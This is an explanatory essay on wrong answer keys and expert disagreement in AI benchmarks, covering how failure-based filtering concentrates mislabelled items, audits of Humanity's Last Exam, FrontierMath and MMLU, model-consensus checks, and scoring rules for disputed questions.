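Language models were scoring above 90% on MMLU by the time *Nature* published *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the journal version of the Humanity's Last Exam paper. Benchmark makers often respond to such high scores by keeping only questions that current models get wrong. This filter also keeps questions with wrong answer keys, because models that answer them correctly are marked wrong.

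Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys. The models fail 98% of those 50, so 49 stay in. The models fail 20% of the 950 sound questions, so 190 of those stay in too. The finished benchmark has 239 questions, and 49 of them, or about 20%, have wrong keys. The contributors' error rate was only 5%. Better models make the problem worse, because they remove more sound questions and hardly any wrongly keyed ones:

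| Sound questions that the models fail | Questions kept | Share of kept questions with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 524 | 9% |
| 20% | 239 | 21% |
| 10% | 144 | 34% |
| 5% | 97 | 51% |
| 1% | 59 | 84% |

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, writes this calculation as

*θ = πc / f*

where π is the share of wrong labels before filtering, c the share of wrongly labelled items that survive the filter, f the share of all items that survive, and θ the share of survivors with wrong labels. In the example, 0.05 × 0.98 / 0.239 = 0.205.

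Guo tested the effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs each labelled with one object class. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice, so Guo could apply any filter and count the wrong labels among the images it kept. Overall, 11.1% of labels were wrong. Among the images that one older classifier (an image-recognition model) got wrong, the share was 28%. All 66 classifiers in a pool got 1,892 images wrong, and 61% of those with a clear verdict had wrong labels. By the formula, about a fifth of wrongly labelled images passed this last filter, compared with fewer than 2% of correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the images that passed were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind of hard image a benchmark maker hopes to collect.

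People can remove many of these errors after filtering. For ImageNet-A, annotators selected clear pictures of single objects from images that a classifier got wrong. In a blind check of a sample, one annotator estimated that 10% of the labels were wrong, a rate no higher than in ImageNet itself. But 32% of the images that ImageNet-Hard took from ImageNet had no correct label, even after the removal of 2,280 images with debatable labels. *SABRE* (2026), which describes a system for building difficult image questions automatically, requires a person to verify every question that the filtering model fails.

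The filter for Humanity's Last Exam passed about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts. If 5% of all attempts had wrong answer keys and 98% of those passed, about 26% of the attempts that reached the expert reviewers would have had wrong keys.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The organisers did not require the exam's reviewers to check a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. That is very little time to find such errors in questions written to be too hard for the best models of the day.

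In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Its agent looked for published research that supported or contradicted each answer, and human experts reviewed a sample of the questions. FutureHouse reported that 29% of the answers conflicted directly with the literature. Such a conflict is strong evidence against an answer but not proof, since papers can be wrong too. The method could also miss wrong answers on topics with no published research.

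The organisers, Phan and colleagues, revised their paper in response. It now reports that experts disagreed with the reference answer on 15.4% of questions overall and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as disputed. The 25% figure is closer to FutureHouse's 29%, although FutureHouse measured conflict with published papers and the organisers measured disagreement among experts.

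The estimated error rate of a benchmark can depend heavily on how reviewers' objections are counted. Suppose 20% of questions are flawed, and three reviewers, working independently, each object to 60% of the flawed questions and mistakenly to 5% of the sound ones. Counting every question with at least one objection gives an error rate of 30%, while requiring at least two gives 14%. The first figure is too high because it includes sound questions that a reviewer objected to, and the second is too low because it leaves out flawed questions that only one reviewer noticed.

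*HLE-Verified* covers all 2,500 questions. A team from the Chinese technology company Alibaba had outside experts judge each question, its answer and its written solution. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 items unchanged. For the others, two groups of experts independently proposed repairs, and another expert chose between or combined them. This repaired 1,143 items. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain because the reviewers disagreed, lacked the expertise, or would have had to add unusual assumptions.

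It would be wrong to conclude that only 27% of the exam was usable. Many of the repairs changed nothing but the written solution, which has no effect on scores. The team tested models on the text-only questions, averaging five attempts at each, and gave separate results for items with a changed question or answer:

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, verified | Changed items, original | Changed items, repaired |
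|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

If scores on unchanged items stayed the same, the share of items that changed equals a model's gain on the whole exam divided by its gain on the changed items. This is 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, for GPT-5.2 and between 24% and 29% for the other models. So roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault that could affect the score.

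All seven models scored higher on the repaired items than on the verified exam as a whole. Grok scored 43% on the repaired items and 29% overall. This fits the filtering account, in which a fairly easy question could enter the exam if its key was wrong. The gap may also exist because the uncertain items are unusually hard or still have wrong keys, which would lower the overall score. The team also used model answers as evidence when making the repairs, so the new keys may favour answers that models tend to give.

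The order of the models did not change, apart from a broken tie. The gap between the highest and lowest scores narrowed slightly, from 20.5 points to 19.2, although the formula with a single m for every model predicts a wider gap. The original scores on the changed items, a rough stand-in for m, ranged from 8% to 20% and were highest for the strongest models. Those models did not necessarily match more wrong keys, because the changed items include questions with faulty wording but a correct answer, which a strong model could often get right anyway.

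Wrong keys also affected the calibration error that the exam reports, which measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. When a model confidently gives a right answer that is marked wrong, it looks overconfident. On the changed items, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the repairs.

The most common answer fault was an incorrect answer, which accounted for about 70% of answer faults in the repaired chemistry items and 97% in biology and medicine. Some of the reviewers' verdicts still involved judgement. One computer science question concerns a technique for speeding up text generation, in which one model proposes words and another accepts or rejects them. It asks how often the second model accepts a proposal if the two models are identical. The acceptance rule compares the two models' probabilities for the word, which are equal, so the theoretical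 rate is exactly 1. The original key gave a rate below 1, because different operations on a graphics chip produce slightly different numbers. The reviewers changed the answer to 1, but an engineer might reasonably defend the old one if the question was about real hardware.

The full set still includes the 689 uncertain items, so even a verified score is not the true success rate. Alibaba's Qwen team took part in the audit, and its own model, Qwen3-Max, appears in the table. That model gained 8.2 points, slightly less than the average of 9.0, so the totals show no sign of favouritism.

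The exam's organisers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, as the testing company Artificial Analysis noted in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026). Scores on it can't be compared directly with scores on the original 2,500 questions, because the selection of questions also changed.

### FrontierMath

The original problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, take specialists hours or days to solve. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, usually a number or formula. This leaves little room for grading error, unless the reference answer itself is wrong. Experts wrote and vetted the problems, and early estimates put the error rate at only 7% to 10%, according to Value The Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*.

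In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the benchmark's public page, carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the problems, and the count grew. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists the changes of 12 June:

| Part of the benchmark | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
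|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

With no lucky matches, a perfect model would score 90% under the earlier estimate of a 10% error rate, but 58% under the later estimate of 42%. The real ceiling was higher if some of the faulty problems still had a usable answer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4 of the corrected version. Anyone who trusted the original estimate and saw scores level off in the fifties could easily have concluded that the models had reached their limit.

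Scores rose for all models, but the rankings stayed similar. The formula shows how both can happen. If e is the same for every model and m is about the same, a higher A always gives a higher observed rate, so even a large share of wrong keys does not change the order. A ranking can therefore be roughly right even when the scores are badly wrong. It is less reliable when models have nearly equal scores, or when one model has memorised the keys.

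An AI-assisted review is likely to catch an algebra mistake that the model can reproduce and check, but it may miss a subtle misconception that the model shares with the problem's writer. The 42% could still be too low for this reason.

### Finding wrong keys by model agreement

MMLU is older and easier than either of these benchmarks, but much larger. Truong and colleagues put it at 14,000 questions in 57 subjects and describe manual audits as very costly. *Are We Done with MMLU?*, the paper that introduced MMLU-Redux, reports that human reviewers found errors in more than 9% of the questions they examined, and estimates from stratified sampling that 6.49% of the whole exam is faulty. Error rates varied widely by subject. In virology, 57% of the questions analysed had some fault. A third had a wrong key, 14% were unclear and 4% had more than one correct answer. A model's virology score on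 the original MMLU is therefore close to meaningless, even though its overall score may be only a few points off.

Strong models can help find such errors cheaply, since a key is worth checking when several of them all choose the same different answer. On 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder posted a preprint that tests this idea on 5,406 MMLU questions with twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that all twelve models agreed on an answer other than the key for 69 questions. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these cases, and in those the key was always wrong and the models' shared answer was right 61 times.

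One disputed question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when somebody buys an entertainment system made in China. The answer key marks both as falling. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models are right, because GDP measures domestic production. The purchase adds to consumption and subtracts the same amount from net exports.

Unanimous opposition from the models was therefore a reliable sign that a key was wrong. Even if all six unsettled keys turn out to be sound, 91% of the flags were right. But the method missed many errors. Of the 85 keys among these questions that the MMLU-Redux reviewers had already corrected, the twelve models unanimously opposed only 34, missing the other 51 (60%). One dissenting model is enough to prevent a flag, so adding models makes each flag more reliable but usually reduces the number of flags.

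If unanimity catches 40% of wrong keys, as it did with 34 of the 85 known ones, then the 63 it caught give a rough estimate of 63 / 0.40 ≈ 158 wrong keys in total, or 2.9% of the questions. This assumes that the 85 known errors are typical. If reviewers and models both tend to notice the same obvious mistakes, the known errors are easier to catch than the rest, and the true total is higher. The estimate is lower than the 6.49% from MMLU-Redux partly because that figure includes ambiguous questions and other faults besides wrong keys.

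Models agreeing on the same answer is a better sign of a faulty key than all of them missing the question. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with ten options per question. All 37 language models in the study missed 160 of the questions, and the key was right for most of those. But on seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer, which differed from the key, and six of the seven had a wrong key or more than one correct option. If the models had picked wrong options at random, only about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one.

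*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, used the same check, reviewing every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. The other low-scoring questions were hard, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models could not see.

### When models share a mistake

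Agreement among models is good evidence against a key only if they rarely make the same mistake. An audit from October 2026 shows that they often do. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of three models that accept both images and text with the key for MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions about images. On 134 questions (8.9%), every model with a machine-readable answer chose the same option, and the key listed a different one. On 17 of those questions, only two models had given a readable answer.

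When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. The figure fell to 26% to 27% when Degtiarev and colleagues shuffled the answers between questions so that only accidental matches remained. They therefore call the 134 questions candidates for human review and do not count them as errors.

If 3% of a hypothetical benchmark's keys are wrong and unanimous opposition catches 40% of them, as in the MMLU study, it correctly flags 1.2% of all questions. If the models also agree on the same wrong option for 0.1% of the sound questions, more than nine in ten flags are correct. At 5%, only about one in five is correct.

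The MMLU and MMStar results are compatible because the two studies used models of different strength. The Colorado researchers used twelve models from three leading companies on an exam that such models have nearly mastered, so shared mistakes on sound questions should be rare. The MMStar audit used two small open models and a small one from OpenAI, which made many more mistakes. It flagged questions about what an image shows most often, at 11.6% for broad impressions and 14.4% for fine detail, and mathematics and reasoning questions least often. A person would have to look at the images to tell whether their labels are worse or the models misread them in similar ways.

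Models from different companies can follow the same convention when they report an answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found 6 questions, out of 198 from a set of difficult science questions called GPQA, on which four models from different families gave the same answer and the grader marked it wrong. Two of the six answers were correct but in a different format. On another question, all four models gave the energy of a chemical reaction as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the reference answer was 11.44 kilojoules per gram. The two numbers describe the same quantity, but chemists usually report it per mole, as the models did. On 530 mathematics problems, the models never agreed on a wrong answer.

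Consensus among models can't reveal an error in the answer key when the models make the same mistake as the question's writer. Their answers match the key and are marked correct, so nobody has a reason to review the question.

### Audits that examine only failures

In many audits, reviewers look only at responses that the grader marked wrong. They can turn failures into successes but never the reverse, so the score can only rise or stay the same, whatever the quality of the benchmark. The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues has this limitation.

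Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 100 of which have wrong keys, and a model matches five of those keys. It loses the point on the other 95, although its answer is correct on 80 of them. An audit of failures adds 80 points. A full audit would also remove the five points the model gained by matching wrong keys, for a net gain of 75. The partial audit therefore overstates the corrected score by 0.5 percentage points, which is e × m, or 10% × 5%. The error can be serious when m is large, for example because the model has memorised the exam. If the model matches 60 of the wrong keys, the overstatement is 6 percentage points.

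If reviewers correct a wrong answer key and rescore every model, a model that matched the old key loses its point. Reviewers then miss a wrong key only if every model in the audit matched it. If they instead add points only to the model whose failures they examined, that model gains an unfair lead over the others.

Deleting suspect questions can inflate a model's score if some of those questions were sound. Suppose a model gets 850 of 1,000 questions right, and reviewers mistakenly delete 30 sound questions that it failed. Its score rises from 85.0% to 87.6% (850 / 970). A higher score after an audit therefore does not show that the audit was right.

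A medical study included questions that the models had answered "correctly", which makes it a useful test of the objection. For *From Small to Large* (2026), researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 612 answer keys without seeing any other model's answers. It first chose its own answer and then rated the key. A second reviewer, with instructions to defend the published key, re-examined every complaint, and a complaint stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key. The results differed greatly between three groups of questions:

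| Group of questions | Keys examined | Keys rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models missed the question | 107 | 65 | 61% |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 13% |
| All twelve models matched the key (random sample) | 60 | 0 | 0% |

The zero in the last row suggests that lucky matches were rare, but 60 is a small sample. If 5% of the keys in that group were faulty, a random sample of 60 would contain none about one time in twenty. For a benchmark with 1,000 questions that every model gets "right", that would leave up to about 50 faulty keys undiscovered. The auditor was also a language model, so it may make the same errors that would produce such matches. The researchers released the rejected questions for doctors to review.

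Removing all 125 rejected questions raised each model's score by two to three points. The order of the twelve models stayed the same, except that two DeepSeek models that had tied at 86.83% ended up 0.3 points apart.

The objection does not explain the rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam. The Alibaba team reviewed every question, including those that models had answered correctly according to the original key, and scores still rose by 8 to 11.5 points. On ImageNet-Hard, Guo rescored models against every object class that human annotators had found in each ImageNet picture. The best model's accuracy changed by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.2 to 2.2), and some models in the top ten moved by up to two places. Wrong labels were common in ImageNet-Hard too, so the share of faulty keys alone does not determine how much a correction changes scores.

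## Questions on which experts legitimately disagree

Correcting an answer key works only if somebody can establish the right answer. The auditors of Humanity's Last Exam left 689 questions uncertain, partly because their reviewers could not agree. Benchmark makers can treat such disagreement as error and settle on one answer through *adjudication*, or treat it as information about the question and keep every expert's answer. Adjudication means discussion or a ruling by another expert.

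### The case for a single key

Much disagreement is error. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes a clear case in which crowd workers judged inferences from sentences like "She began the book", where the reader has to supply the missing activity, such as reading. The workers disagreed because they found it hard to imagine a different scenario, but typically only one of the labels was correct. Keeping all their answers would have preserved the mistakes.

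A single answer key is also easier to check, because anyone who doubts a label can ask who chose it and why, and can challenge it. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) give this reason in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* for settling on one label per item in a benchmark of word meanings.

The main problem with using stricter guidelines to resolve disagreement is false certainty. Aroyo and Welty (2015) found in *Truth Is a Lie* that increasingly precise guidelines eliminated disagreement between annotators without improving label quality. Under one set of guidelines, annotators had to assume that geographic relations are static. A sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos" in the nation's capital therefore places her in the capital, although on one clear reading she has left it. Annotators who follow the rule will agree, and a model that reads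 the sentence the other way will be marked wrong.

### The case for keeping every answer

Aroyo and Welty asked annotators what medical relation a sentence expresses between two terms. One sentence says that people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus during the Second World War, when antibiotics were in short supply. Annotators disagreed about whether this sentence expresses that antibiotics treat typhus. A reader who thinks about why the shortage mattered will say it does, while a more literal reader will say it doesn't. Annotators did not disagree about another sentence, which calls antibiotics the first-line treatment. The amount of disagreement therefore showed how clearly each sentence expressed the relation, which a single label would have hidden.

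Aroyo and Welty keep this information by counting how many annotators chose each relation. For one sentence, all 13 choices were "symptom". For another, the 15 choices were spread over six relations, and the most common, "symptom", was chosen only six times.

Such a spread could still be random noise. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this by collecting 50 ratings for each of 500 sentence pairs. Raters used a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. Removing unreliable raters and unusable pairs left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. The researchers set aside ten ratings per pair and fitted two models to the rest. The first was a single bell curve around one true value, as random noise would produce, and the second could have several peaks, to represent groups of people who read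 the sentences differently.

For most pairs, the extra peaks made no difference. Where they did, they usually improved predictions of the unseen ratings and rarely worsened them. So some disagreements reappear with new raters, and averaging the ratings may produce a value that describes neither group. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski conclude that evaluations should reward models for predicting the whole distribution of human judgements.

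Barbara Plank called such differences *human label variation* in a 2022 paper on ground truth in data, modelling and evaluation. Chew and colleagues use her term for tasks where the true label may differ between annotators. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed research published at seven leading venues from 2020 to 2025. They go further and call the usual reliance on a single ground truth a fallacy.

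Keeping the disagreement is expensive. In Aroyo and Welty's experiments, the distribution of answers stabilized only at about 15 annotators per sentence. At that rate, the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam would need 37,500 expert answers. More fundamentally, a common mistake can look like a legitimate point of view. MMLU's question about imports and GDP has one right answer, even if four in ten experts get it wrong. Aroyo and Welty's claim that outside mathematics truth is "entirely relative" and closely tied to consensus is too strong for many benchmark questions.

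The right treatment therefore depends on why people disagree. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes in the labelling of AI outputs as safe or unsafe:

- Annotators misunderstand the task, for example by judging the user's request when they should judge the model's response. Better training and quality control can fix this.
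- The policy is unclear. A ban on "offensive language" doesn't settle whether a teacher may quote some, and the remedy is to rewrite the policy.
- Annotators hold different values, so somebody has to decide how to accommodate them.

A majority vote treats all three causes of disagreement alike and can discard a minority's view in the last case. The causes overlap, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. Chew and colleagues propose a statistical check for whether a task behaves as if it had one shared truth or several individual ones. This could help evaluators decide whether to combine the labels.

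### Ten experts who split six to four

Suppose ten experts judge whether the typhus sentence expresses that antibiotics treat the disease. Six say yes and four say no. The mark for a model's answer depends on the scoring rule:

| Scoring rule | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 |
| Unanimity required | Item dropped | Item dropped |
| Adjudicator rules "yes" | 1 | 0 |
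| Adjudicator rules "no" | 0 | 1 |
| Credit equal to the share of experts who agree | 0.6 | 0.4 |

These differences can decide a comparison between models. For example, experts might be unanimous on 80 items of a 100-item benchmark and split six to four on the other 20. Two models answer all 80 unanimous items correctly, but on the disputed items one always gives the majority's answer and the other always gives the minority's. Majority vote gives them 100% and 80%. Scoring only the 80 unanimous items gives both 100%. Credit in proportion to the share of experts who chose each answer gives them 92% and 88%, as does an adjudicator who sides with the majority on 12 of the 20 disputed items. The same answers therefore produce a lead of 20 points, zero or 4, depending on the scoring method.

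Credit by share does not reward a model for knowing that experts are divided. A model that always answers "yes" to such a question earns 0.6 on average. One that answers "yes" 60% of the time, in proportion to expert opinion, earns only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. To test whether a model recognises the division, an evaluator can ask it for probabilities and compare them with the experts' shares. One simple measure adds the squared differences for the two answers, so that lower is better:

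| Model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" | Distance from the experts' 60% and 40% |
|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.02 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.32 |
| 0% and 100% | 0.72 |

A panel of ten experts gives only a rough estimate of how the profession is divided. If six of the ten say yes, the 95% interval for the share of the profession that would say yes runs from about 31% to 83%. Even if the profession were evenly divided, a panel of ten would split six to four or more unevenly about three times in four. This uncertainty affects both majority vote and credit by share, but majority vote still awards a full point to one side.

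### Raters who would accept both answers

The same person may also find more than one answer reasonable. A comment may be toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this *rating indeterminacy* in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* and attribute it to missing context and incomplete definitions of words such as "toxic". Rating indeterminacy complicates choosing an LLM judge, because evaluators usually pick the one whose ratings best match people's.

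Most rating tasks use *forced choice*, in which the rater must select exactly one option. The alternative is a *response set*, in which the rater marks every option that could reasonably apply. For the question "Is this comment toxic?", the rater could mark only yes, only no, or both.

Suppose 20% of raters consider only "yes" reasonable, 50% only "no", and 30% both. If those in the last group choose at random when they have to pick one, forced choice produces 35% "yes" and 65% "no". With response sets, 50% accept "yes" and 80% accept "no". These figures add up to more than 100% because some raters accept both. Evaluators can then encode the ratings in four ways, each with its own measures of agreement:

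| Rating format | What the encoding keeps | Values for "yes" and "no" | Example of an agreement measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Most common answer | 0 and 1 | Hit rate, the share of items on which judge and people match |
| Forced choice | Share choosing each answer | 0.35 and 0.65 | Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two distributions |
| Response set | Every answer that at least half accept | 1 and 1 | Coverage, which compares sets of accepted answers |
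| Response set | Share accepting each answer | 0.5 and 0.8 | Mean squared error |

When raters must choose one answer, evaluators can't later recover which other answers they would have accepted. The original comment, which 50% of raters would accept as toxic, gets 35% "yes" and 65% "no". A second comment would get the same ratings if 35% of raters accepted only "yes", 65% accepted only "no", and nobody accepted both. A moderator who removes any comment that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic should remove the first but not the second, yet their forced-choice ratings are identical. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice ratings determine the response sets, meaning the answers each rater would accept, only if the instructions say what to do when several answers seem right. Adding a "maybe" option for exactly that case would be enough here.

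One recommended measure of agreement between a judge and human raters is the mean squared error between their response-set shares. For each item, the evaluator subtracts the judge's share for each answer from the human share, then adds up the squared differences. The evaluator then averages these totals over all items. A judge has shares because it can rate the same item several times.

Suppose two hypothetical judges rate the original comment. Judge A has the same response sets as the human raters but always answers "yes" when it accepts both options, so its forced-choice shares are 50% and 50%. Judge B never accepts both, and its shares are 35% and 65% in either format.

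| | Distance from people, forced choice | Distance from people, response sets | Moderator's decision using this judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.045 | 0 | Remove |
| Judge B | 0 | 0.045 | Keep |

Judge A and the raters mark the same answers as reasonable, and judge A leads the moderator to the right decision, even though only judge B looks perfect when measured by forced choice.

Guerdan and colleagues looked for this effect with eight commercial language models on 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. Each model rated every item ten times in each format. The human data contained only forced-choice ratings, so the researchers simulated the missing response sets. They varied the probability that a person who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, using the range they had estimated for the models. They then used each agreement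 measure to select a judge and checked how well that judge filtered content and estimated the share of outputs with a given property.

On the toxicity task, forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh of eight. Mistral Small was the best judge when measured against the simulated response sets, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with human decisions. On a summary-fluency task, one forced-choice measure selected GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which increased the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1.

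The 30% figure is close to a worst case. On one textual inference task, the usual method picked the best judge. When few raters would have accepted a second answer, the best measure comparing forced-choice distributions did nearly as well as response sets. A bigger weakness is that nobody observed the human response sets, so the size of the loss depends on the simulation. All eight models are also old, although newer judges could have the same problem of resolving doubtful cases differently from people.

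Collecting response sets need not be very expensive. When the researchers used both formats for only 100 items and estimated the rest, they selected judges almost as good as those they selected with complete data. But marking every reasonable option may take raters more effort per item.

### Does human agreement cap model performance?

If people agree on only 82% of items, it may seem that no model can meaningfully score higher. This is wrong when each item has a true answer and the raters make independent mistakes. Two such raters who are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no items agree on only 82% of them, but a perfect model agrees with either rater whenever that rater is right, which is 90% of the time. In general, if each rater is right with probability *a*, the perfect model's advantage is

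*a − [a² + (1 − a)²] = (1 − a)(2a − 1)*

which is positive whenever the raters do better than chance but are not perfect.

Errors in the answer key limit the model's score, and a more accurate key raises that limit. If the key is the majority vote of three independent raters who are each right 90% of the time, it is right 97.2% of the time, so a perfect model scores 97.2%. A fourth rater with the same 90% accuracy would score about 88% against that key.

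This reasoning fails when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose that 8 of 100 items mislead both raters into the same wrong answer, and that each rater makes two further mistakes on different items. Each is still right 90% of the time, but they now agree on 96 items. A perfect model agrees with each rater on only 90, so it looks worse than a human rater. A model that makes only the eight shared mistakes agrees with each rater on 98. Comparing models with human raters would then favour the model that shares the raters' errors.

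The argument also fails when a question has no correct answer. If a profession splits 60 to 40 on a question of values, it is meaningless to say that a rater is "right 90% of the time." Two experts chosen at random agree 52% of the time, while a model that always gives the majority view agrees with a random expert 60% of the time. The model needs no knowledge that the experts lack to reach this higher rate. Agreement on such a question does have a cap, since no single answer can match the views of more than 60% of experts.

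### Disputed questions among model failures

Filtering a benchmark for questions that models fail can turn up disputed answers as well as wrong ones. Guo measured this on VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about photographs. Ten people answered each question, and the most common answer became the official one. Guo gave 50,000 of the questions to six models that accept images and text, and counted a response as correct only if it matched the official answer.

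On 13% of all the questions, at most three of the ten annotators had given the official answer. These strongly disputed questions made up 53% of the questions that all six models failed. The questions that all six models failed were 13.4% of the total, which implies that they included about 55% of the strongly disputed questions and about 7% of the rest.

One question asks what kind of traveller would appreciate an advertisement on a bus. The official answer is "london traveler", which three annotators wrote, while two wrote "tourist". The models answered "tourist" and were marked wrong. Another question asks why an animal's stripe is the way it is. One annotator wrote "photoshop", which became the official answer, and the others gave answers including heredity, paint and a birth defect.

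Open-ended questions cause more disputes than yes-or-no questions and are harder for models, but this does not fully explain why disputes are so common among the questions that every model failed. Under a looser definition of a dispute, in which fewer than half of the annotators gave the official answer, 34% of all open-ended questions were disputed, compared with 79% of the open-ended questions that every model failed. Strict matching does not explain the pattern either. VQA's scoring rule accepts any answer that at least three annotators gave, and when Guo used that rule, the share of disputed questions among those that every model failed rose from 66% to 77%.

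Not all of these disputes are legitimate disagreements, and the annotators were not experts. *Visual Question* (2016), which studied an earlier version of the benchmark, found that people gave different answers because the picture showed too little, the question was subjective ("Does this picture look scary?"), or they used synonyms or different levels of detail. An evaluator can accept synonyms without deciding whether experts disagree.

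Selecting hard questions does not necessarily lead to more disputes. Guo expected many disputes in AdVQA, whose makers kept questions that had fooled a model, but only 10.5% of its questions were disputed, compared with 19.2% in VQA v2. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), which introduced AdVQA, describes an extra check in which two people judged whether the image was necessary and sufficient to answer each question, and a third settled any disagreement. Guo suggests that this check removed ambiguous questions, though he thought of this explanation only after seeing the result.

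### A benchmark that publishes every reviewer's choice

A benchmark can use a single reference answer for each item and still preserve the disagreement behind it. In lexEN, a benchmark from Philippov and colleagues, a model must choose the meaning of a word in a sentence from the senses listed in WordNet, a large dictionary database. The researchers started with 4,917 items from an earlier benchmark. Language models flagged 363 whose labels looked doubtful, and three professional lexicographers independently reviewed each of these. If at least two chose the same sense, it became the reference answer. Otherwise, the researchers removed the item. The release also contains each reviewer's choice and any explanation they wrote, so other researchers can score models against the full set of opinions.

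All three reviewers chose the same sense for 124 items, and two of the three agreed on another 183. The remaining 56 had no majority. Fleiss' kappa across all 363 items was 0.537, which is low for professionals, but the models had selected these items because their labels were doubtful.

Many of the disputes were over very fine distinctions. For example, reviewers split over the word "evidence" in a sentence about a court ruling, where there was "no evidence" that passion had driven the jury. Two chose the everyday sense, grounds for belief, and the third chose the legal sense. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses, unanimous agreement rose from 35.5% to 63.1% of items, and kappa rose to 0.740.

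Merging categories always makes matches easier, so the researchers also merged senses at random into groups of the same sizes. This raised kappa by 0.093 on average, compared with 0.203 for the real groups. The real groups came from the researchers' own dictionary project, but kappa also rose with three publicly available groupings, to between 0.575 and 0.683.

The models had trouble with the same distinctions. On the 307 reviewed items that stayed in the benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 66.1% with the fine senses and 87.0% with the merged ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 improved by similar amounts.

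These items also test the human-ceiling argument. With the fine senses, the average kappa was 0.600 between two reviewers and about 0.55 between a reviewer and a model. If the reviewers had made only independent errors around one true sense, a perfect model would have agreed with them more than they agreed with one another. The models did not, so either the models made mistakes of their own or the reviewers shared conventions that the models lacked. The comparison slightly favors the reviewers because it leaves out the 56 items on which no two reviewers chose the same sense. With the merged senses, the two figures were nearly equal, at 0.805 and 0.812.

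The models agreed with one another (kappa of 0.932 on the merged senses) much more than with the reviewers. Philippov and colleagues attribute this to shared biases. In one sentence about a "negotiation text", all three reviewers took "negotiation" to mean the activity of negotiating, while all three models chose "a discussion intended to produce an agreement".

On the full benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 95.6%, Claude Fable 5 95.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.9%. The gap between first and third is about 34 items, but 183 of the reference answers were decided by a two-to-one vote among reviewers. One of these items concerns the word "best" in "the best thing we can do". Two reviewers and GPT-5.5 took it to mean "most advisable", while the third reviewer, Claude and Gemini took it as the ordinary superlative of "good". Under the single reference answer, GPT-5.5 gets a full point and the other two models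 get none. If credit were proportional to the reviewers' votes, GPT-5.5 would get 0.67 and the other two 0.33 each.

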